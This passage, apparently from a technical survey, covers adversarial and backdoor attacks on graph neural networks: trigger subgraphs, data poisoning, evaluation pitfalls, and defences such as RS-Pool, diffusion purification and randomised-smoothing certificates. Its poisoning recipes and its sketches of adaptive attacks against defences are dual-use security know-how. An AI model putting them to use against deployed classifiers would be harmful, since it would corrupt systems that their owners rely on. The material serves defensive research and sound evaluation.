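small. Ordinary training on the poisoned data already reduces both sums, since the data contain many clean graphs and some with the trigger. The attacker therefore needs no meta-gradient and no surrogate. Metattack has to work against the training process, whereas a backdoor attacker can let training do the work for him.

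### How well backdoors work

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the backdoor attack on graph classifiers. The trigger is a random subgraph that replaces the connections among randomly chosen nodes. By default, it has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph and about 80 per cent of its possible edges, and the attacker puts it into 5 per cent of the training graphs.

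They tested it on Bitcoin transaction graphs labelled illicit or legitimate, Twitter networks of fake and genuine users, and COLLAB. The attack success rate is the share of test graphs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The table gives the results for a GIN.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Accuracy on clean graphs, before and after | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.78, 0.75 |
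| Attacker's class without any trigger | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Trigger in test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Trigger in training and test graphs | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Clean accuracy fell by only two or three points, which an owner would struggle to notice without a clean model for comparison.

The success rates are meaningful only when compared with the other rows. A classifier trained on clean data already misclassified 40 per cent of illicit Bitcoin transactions as legitimate. On COLLAB, adding the trigger only to the test graphs produced the attacker's class in 52 per cent of cases, so poisoning the training data added 23 percentage points. On Twitter, poisoning added 58 points, the clearest success of the three.

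The attack also needs few examples. Five per cent of the Bitcoin training set is 22 graphs. Zhang and colleagues drew these from both classes, so only about half got a false label.

The model doesn't seem to learn the trigger's exact shape. On Twitter, a new random subgraph for each graph worked almost as well as a fixed one, with a success rate of 0.81 compared with 0.82. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the random subgraphs are similar enough for the model to treat them alike. Since the node features in these tests are the degrees, the model may be responding to an unusually dense patch. This would fit with the success rate on Twitter falling to 0.28 when the trigger replaced connections among nodes that were already densely connected.

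Trigger placement can also help hide the attack. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses GNNExplainer, which estimates how much each part of a graph contributes to a prediction, to place the trigger at the least important nodes. *Graph Backdoor* (2020) introduced GTA, which fits the trigger's edges and node features to each graph. According to *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this can achieve a higher success rate than a fixed pattern.

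Checking the labels of contributed graphs offers limited protection. *DMGNN* (2024) describes a clean-label version in which the attacker changes no labels. In federated learning, where participants train on their own data and share only model updates, the owner of the final model can't inspect the graphs. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how malicious participants can plant triggers in their local graphs and pass the backdoor on to the shared model.

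## Judging a reported result: measures, baselines and defended models

Papers on these attacks report success rates, accuracies, AUCs and numbers of edits. The same outcomes can give very different figures, depending on which cases the researchers count and how they score failures.

### Success rates and edit counts

Suppose a graph classifier labels 80 of 100 test graphs correctly. An attack with a budget of ten flips makes it mislabel 40 of those 80, using three flips each time, and fails on the other 40. The 20 graphs that the classifier mislabeled before the attack stay mislabeled.

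| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Successes among graphs the model had right | 50% |
| Changed predictions among all graphs | 40% |
| Wrong answers after the attack, among all graphs | 60% |
| Fall in accuracy | 40 points, or half the original accuracy |
| Average flips, successes only | 3.0 |
| Average flips, with each failure counted as ten | 6.5 |

The first measure is usually the best for comparing attacks, because it excludes errors the model made before the attack. An attack that did nothing would still score 20 per cent on the third measure. A reader who has only the accuracies before and after the attack can estimate the first measure by dividing the accuracy after by the accuracy before and subtracting the result from one, provided the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

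Average edit counts can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 80 graphs with three flips each, and a second fools it on the same 40 with three flips each and on 20 more with eight flips each. The second attack is stronger, but it averages 4.7 flips per success, compared with 3.0 for the first. If each failure counts as ten flips, as in the TGA experiments on future links, the second attack averages 6.0 and the first 6.5, which is the right order. But those averages depend on the budget. A clearer report gives the share of cases that each attack changes with at most one flip, at most two, and so on. Here both attacks reach 50 per cent at three flips, and the second reaches 75 per cent at eight.

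The name of a measure can mislead too. Ngo and colleagues report misclassification rates, but the pseudocode for their benchmark scores a target as 1 if the model still classifies it correctly, and calls the average a "success rate". Someone who implemented it literally would get 70 per cent where the paper has 30. They also describe a rise from 27.76 to 32.48 per cent as a relative increase of 4.72 per cent, but the increase is 4.72 percentage points, or 17 per cent in relative terms.

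A success rate measured on a small sample is very uncertain. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 20 targets, its true success rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 per cent. With 50 successes on 100 targets, the range is about 40 to 60 per cent.

### Reading an AUC

AUC is the chance that a link predictor scores a random true link above a random absent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0 means the predictor ranks every absent link above every true one, as in Lin and colleagues' results for shared-neighbour scores on NS. The model's owner could correct this by reversing the ranking of the attacked links, but would have to know which links those are.

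The value also depends on how many untouched links the test includes. Suppose a model ranks 100 true and 100 absent links perfectly, and an attacker then moves ten true links to the bottom of the ranking and ten absent links to the top. On the 20 attacked links, the AUC is 0. On all 200 links it is 0.81, because 8,100 (90 × 90) of the 10,000 pairs of a true and an absent link are still in the right order. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 0.81 and didn't know that just a tenth of the links were attacked would think the attack was mild.

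A successful attack can also leave the AUC unchanged. If all true links score 0.9 and all absent links score 0.1, and an attack lowers the true links' scores to 0.4, the AUC remains 1. A model with a threshold of 0.5 would now predict no links, however. A tester should therefore report both the AUC and the attack's success rate at the threshold the model will use.

### What the 2026 benchmark found about unfair comparisons

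Ngo and colleagues identify several recurring faults in tests of node attacks. Researchers often use attack-specific GNN settings or a single fixed data split, and they often test a new attack under better conditions than its baselines.

In their own procedure, they tune the surrogates as well as the victims, using the same ranges of settings for both. They use five random splits, with three runs on each. In every run they attack 50 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin, and ten chosen at random.

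Leaving the victim model untuned can make an attack look either weaker or stronger. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to fool than models with fixed settings. For SGA, an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target, the misclassification rate of a poisoned GIN differed by 15 points on average between tuned and fixed settings. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made models more robust.

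The choice of victim could reverse the ranking of attacks. PR-BCD used a GCN as its surrogate, and under evasion it beat Nettack against GCN victims at all five budgets on both Cora and Citeseer. Against three other kinds of GNN, it no longer beat even the simple gradient attack FGA.

The benchmark's naive baseline, which uses no model, ranked last on average against undefended models on homophilic graphs. Against defended models on the same graphs, however, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the more complex attacks may have achieved less than their developers claim.

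Another explanation is that most of these attacks may have chosen edges that the defences are good at removing, because they optimised their flips against an undefended surrogate. Ngo and colleagues included a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, and they report only marginal differences from the ordinary version. But they left out attacks designed around the core mechanism of each defence, arguing that neither side knows the other's strategy in practice. That assumption is reasonable for some attackers, but risky when the defence's code is published.

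The defence GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero under every evasion attack on Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, because it deleted all the edges. A model that ignores the edges is immune to edge flips, but then there is no reason to use a GNN. Every test of a defence should therefore include a model without edges as a baseline. For molecules, this could be a classifier that only counts the atoms of each type, and for links, one that compares only the features of the two nodes.

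Poisoning attacks succeeded more often than evasion attacks, but retraining alone may explain part of the difference, as it probably did in the knowledge-graph tests. Against RUNG, the strongest defence on heterophilic graphs, the naive baseline's success rate on Squirrel was 2 per cent under evasion and 11 per cent under poisoning.

### Applying the same checks to links and graphs

The benchmark covers only node classifiers, but its rules for choosing and assessing models follow Errica, Podda and colleagues' *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2020). For whole graphs, *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 benchmark by Wang, Luo and colleagues on the robustness of hierarchical pooling methods. That benchmark compares pooling methods, whereas Ngo and colleagues compare attacks,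 and it doesn't address simple pooling by sum, mean or maximum.

A tester can adapt the rule for choosing targets to link prediction and graph classification. For link prediction, the tester could use separate groups of node pairs with high link degree, low link degree, high margin and low margin, plus a random group. Real and absent links should be grouped separately, because hiding a link can be much harder or easier than faking one. For graph classification, graph size can replace degree.

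A comparison between attacks with equal budgets is still unfair if one attack can try more altered graphs than another. The tester should record how many times each attack runs the victim model and give random search the same number of tries. Random search has performed very well on PROTEINS under these conditions.

Random search can also show that a gradient attack is weak. In Ennadir and colleagues' tests on the NCI1 molecules, a GCN with max pooling kept 19.7 per cent accuracy under a gradient attack but only 9.6 per cent under random search. A tester gets closest to the worst case by running every attack on every graph and counting the model as failing on a graph if any attack succeeds.

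### Comparisons across the three tasks

Chen and colleagues developed *GraphAttacker* (2021) because most earlier attacks worked on only one task. Their framework attacks node classifiers, link predictors and graph classifiers with the same three networks, one that generates graphs and two that evaluate them. The networks' structure and the attack strategy change with the task. The similarity modification rate, a measure of similarity between nodes, limits the edits.

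Chen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on all three tasks. For link prediction, at least, whether the claim holds depends on the measure, because on NS their attack had only a slightly higher success rate than IGA against the auto-encoder and changed far more edges.

Using one framework doesn't make the success rates for different tasks comparable either. The same budget is more generous for some targets than others, and a random flip is more likely to change some kinds of prediction than others. A more informative experiment would train one GCN on one graph, with one output layer for node classes and another for links. The attacker would have the same budget and number of tries for both tasks, and each success rate would appear next to the rate for random flips. Graph classification is harder to include because it needs a different dataset.

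*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer way of using GNNs, in which a developer trains a GNN on a large amount of unlabeled data, freezes it, and then learns a small "prompt" for each new task. The prompt can be a vector added to the node features. The paper also explores link prediction and graph classification, but its main tests are on node classification, with an attacker who edits the graph before the developer learns the prompt.

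The first proposed defence, MD-PT, adds special prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few neighbours or with neighbours unlike themselves. The second, IA-PT, first trains a network on node features alone, then uses that network's most confident predictions as extra labels for learning the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Cora with five labelled nodes per class. GPF and GPPT are earlier prompts without a defence.

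| Prompt | Clean graph | Metattack, 25% of edges | Random, 50% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPF | 66.7 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| GPPT | 67.8 | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| MD-PT | 62.5 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| IA-PT | 68.9 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

IA-PT lost almost no accuracy, even when half the edges were changed at random. Its extra labels come from a network that does not take the edges as input, so changing edges cannot corrupt them. The natural baseline is that network alone, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on the graph.

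Song and colleagues also report results under "adaptive" attacks, where IA-PT with the same pre-trained model scored between 63 and 66 per cent. They took the altered graphs from a collection by Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022), using those built to defeat GNNGuard and three other older defences, so the results test whether attacks adapted to other defences transfer to the new prompts. An attack adapted to MD-PT would try to add edges that MD-PT's rules for finding vulnerable nodes miss.

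### Singular pooling

Most defences remove suspicious edges or change how nodes combine messages. Ennadir and colleagues instead change the pooling step of a graph classifier. Their method, RS-Pool, looks for the direction that the node vectors have most in common. If h_u is the final vector of node u, this is the unit vector v that maximises

$$\sum_u (h_u\cdot v)^2$$

known as the dominant right singular vector of the matrix of node vectors. The pooled vector is τv, where τ sets its length. To find v, the method starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by HᵀH, where H has one row per node, and rescales it to length 1 each time. Two rounds were enough for a GCN.

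A few edits should not change the main direction much if the largest singular value, σ₁, is well above the second largest, σ₂. These values measure how strongly the node vectors line up with the main direction and with the next one. But a single long vector can determine the main direction. If ten nodes all have the vector (1, 0), the main direction is (1, 0). If an attack changes one of them to (0, 4), the main direction becomes (0, 1), even though the other nine are unchanged. The mean would move only from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.4).

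Ennadir and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far changes in the node features can move the pooled vector. For a GCN, the bound for mean pooling is the bound for sum pooling divided by the number of nodes, and they conclude that mean pooling is more robust in large or sparse graphs. But the next layer can cancel this difference by rescaling its input. In graphs with 30 nodes, multiplying the mean by 30 gives the sum, and therefore the same predictions. The experiments don't support a general advantage for mean pooling either. Under the gradient attack, sum pooling kept more accuracy than mean pooling on PROTEINS (45.8 against 34.2 per cent) and NCI1 (23.4 against 14.1), but less on the protein collection D&D (6.7 against 12.6).

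The bound for RS-Pool has the same limitation. Two vectors of length τ are at most 2τ apart, so a small τ guarantees a small movement, but the label may still change. In practice, lowering τ made attacks less successful, but lowering it too far reduced clean accuracy.

The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN with RS-Pool when the attacker could change up to 30 per cent of each graph's edges. The last column gives the best result among the seven other pooling methods under the gradient attack.

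| Collection | Clean | Gradient | Random search | Genetic search | Best other method, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.5% | 51.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% | 48.5% |
| D&D | 74.6% | 30.4% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 16.6% |
| NCI1 | 70.1% | 26.3% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 23.9% |
| ENZYMES | 32.8% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| IMDB-B | 62.0% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 61.3% |
| REDDIT-B | 75.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 69.0% |

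RS-Pool did best under the gradient attack on all six collections and two others. The gain is large only on D&D, and even there the attack fooled the model on about 59 per cent of the graphs the model had classified correctly. On NCI1 the figure is about 62 per cent, and random search did almost as much damage as the gradient attack. The attack budget on NCI1 allows nine changes to a molecule with about 32 bonds, which may well change the molecule's correct label too.

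The model that appears almost perfectly robust on IMDB-B had an accuracy of only 62 per cent before the attack, on two equally common classes. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent under any attack. The REDDIT-B comparison also needs checking, because three of the other pooling methods have identical average accuracies under the gradient and genetic attacks, which may be a copying error.

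With a GIN instead of a GCN, RS-Pool was again the most robust method under the gradient attack, but it lost more accuracy on clean graphs. On PROTEINS it scored 70.1 per cent on clean graphs and 43.1 per cent under attack, while max pooling scored 75.8 and 41.3.

Other defences made a bigger difference than the pooling step did. On D&D, replacing the GCN with R-GCN, a version designed to give less weight to suspicious messages, raised the accuracy of RS-Pool under attack from 30.4 to 61.4 per cent. The best of the other pooling methods reached 58.7 per cent with R-GCN.

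Ennadir and colleagues describe general-purpose attacks, none of which exploits how RS-Pool works. Their "PGD" attack is the greedy gradient rule of Dai and colleagues, not projected gradient descent, which the abbreviation usually means. An attack adapted to RS-Pool would choose flips that bring σ₂ closer to σ₁, so that a small further change can swing the main direction. It would also average its gradients over several random starting vectors.

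Anyone implementing RS-Pool should follow the paper's definition instead of its pseudocode. The pseudocode returns τHv, which has one entry per node, so its length changes from graph to graph. The code also has to choose the sign of v consistently, because v and −v both satisfy the definition.

### Diffusion-based purification

A different approach is to repair the graph before giving it to the model. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* introduced DiffSP, which does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic data step by step.

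1. Train the classifier on clean graphs, then train the diffusion model on clean graphs separately.
2. When a new graph arrives, estimate how suspicious each node is.
3. Add random noise to the edges, with more noise where both ends look suspicious.
4. Remove the noise in four to six steps with the diffusion model, while steering the result towards the graph that arrived so that it keeps its meaning.
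5. Classify the repaired graph.

The measure of suspicion compares the distances from a node's vector to the vectors of its k nearest nodes. With r_j for the distance to the jth nearest, the score is

$$-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the four nearest distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 1.7. If they are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5. A node with no close neighbours among the vectors therefore gets a high score. The assumption is that an attack pushes nodes away from the regions where clean nodes lie, but an unusual clean node can also have a high score.

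The table shows accuracy averaged over three attacks (GradArgmax, PR-BCD and CAMA-subgraph), with a stated budget of 20 per cent of the edges. The third column gives the best average among the 11 other methods in the comparison, and the last column gives DiffSP's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

| Collection | Undefended GCN | Best other method | DiffSP | DiffSP, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
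| MUTAG | 48.9% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 55.3% | 70.5% | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 37.3% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 47.9% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 67.4% |
| COLLAB | 51.9% | 67.3% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

DiffSP's results varied little between attacks, which matters because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. By contrast, a rival called IDGL beat DiffSP on MUTAG under CAMA-subgraph, with 73.9 per cent, but fell to 47.8 per cent under GradArgmax. The MUTAG averages are uncertain because each test set has only about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes the score by about five points.

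None of these attacks was adapted to DiffSP. The attacker computed the flips on a GCN with the same architecture as the classifier but without the purifier, which is DiffSP's main component. The flips were therefore designed for a model nearly identical to the undefended GCN and did not account for the purifier. A tester could attack the whole system with a query-based search that passes every candidate graph through the purifier before classification. Because the purifier is random, the search should average the loss over several runs for each candidate.

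The budget may also be twice as large as it sounds. The paper lists 39.6 edges for the average MUTAG molecule and 193.1 for the average IMDB-BINARY graph. These are double the usual figures because the paper counts each edge in both directions. If the attacks used the same count, a budget of 20 per cent of the edges allows eight flips in an average molecule, which has about 20 bonds.

The table of results has no column for clean graphs, so it doesn't show how purification affects scores when there is no attack. The node-classification tests suggest that it may lower them. On a network of Amazon products, DiffSP scored 84.6 per cent after random edge additions, while an undefended GCN scored 85.4. Its developers explain that many random edges look plausible, so the purifier can't tell them from real ones and may damage the graph.

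A DiffSP purifier trained on IMDB-MULTI worked almost as well on IMDB-BINARY as one trained on IMDB-BINARY itself, with 73.9 per cent under the PR-BCD attack compared with 74.1. The developers see this as evidence that DiffSP learns what clean graphs of a given kind look like. Both collections contain film collaborations, so a harder test would be to train on films and purify molecules. The developers leave link prediction to future work.

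### Certificates

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate proves that no set of edits within a given budget can change the model's answer, so it also holds against adapted attacks. Accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget is at least the share of test graphs that are both correctly classified and certified, and at most the accuracy that remains after the strongest known attack.

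The bounds for RS-Pool limit how far the pooled vector moves, but they are not certificates in this sense because they don't establish that this distance is smaller than the distance to the nearest wrong answer.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get a certificate, and *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* applies it to both node and graph classifiers. The model's owner makes many noisy copies of the input graph, switching each pair of nodes between connected and unconnected with probability q, and takes the classifier's most common answer. Suppose q is 0.1 and 95 per cent of the noisy copies get the label "toxic". To certify that label against an attacker who flips one pair, the owner has to work out how far that share could fall.

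In the noisy copies of the clean graph, the pair keeps its original value 90 per cent of the time. After the attack, it has that value only 10 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the model answers "toxic" for every copy with the original value, which accounts for 0.90 of the 0.95. The attack shrinks this part to 0.10. The remaining 0.05 comes from copies with the other value, which are now nine times as common, so it grows to 0.45. The total is 0.55, still a majority. In general, if p is the original share and is at least 1 − q, the share after one flip is at least

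$$q+\frac{1-q}{q}\big(p-(1-q)\big)$$

With p at 0.94 the result is 0.46, and the certificate fails. By the same reasoning, a certificate for two flips requires p above 0.9938. Since the owner estimates p from a limited number of copies, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which a report should state.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which may be less accurate than the original. With q at 0.1, a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds would gain about 40 false bonds and lose three real ones in each noisy copy. Few classifiers could still recognise it, so Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) developed a version of smoothing for sparse data that uses different probabilities for adding and deleting edges.

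Ennadir and colleagues combined smoothing with RS-Pool and measured accuracies of 59.3 per cent on PROTEINS and 49.7 per cent on D&D under the gradient attack. These figures are for one attack, and another could lower them. Certifying an accuracy would require doing the calculation above for every test graph.

A bigger certified budget isn't always better when the graph determines the label. Dimethyl ether is two flips away from ethanol, for example, so a certificate for ethanol that covered any two flips would guarantee that the model gives both molecules the same label.

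The calculation doesn't depend on what the answer describes, so it also works for a link predictor that answers "link" or "no link" for one pair. The noise should leave the target pair alone, because the attacker can't edit it. Sparsity is an even bigger obstacle here. On a graph the size of Cora, 5,412 other pairs include one of the two end nodes, and with q at 0.1 about 540 of them would change in every copy. Two average nodes have only about eight links in total, so the noise would have to add edges far less often than it deletes them.

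This covers only evasion. If the owner retrains the link predictor on the altered graph, the model's weights also change. The same argument would then hold only if the owner trained a new model on every noisy copy.
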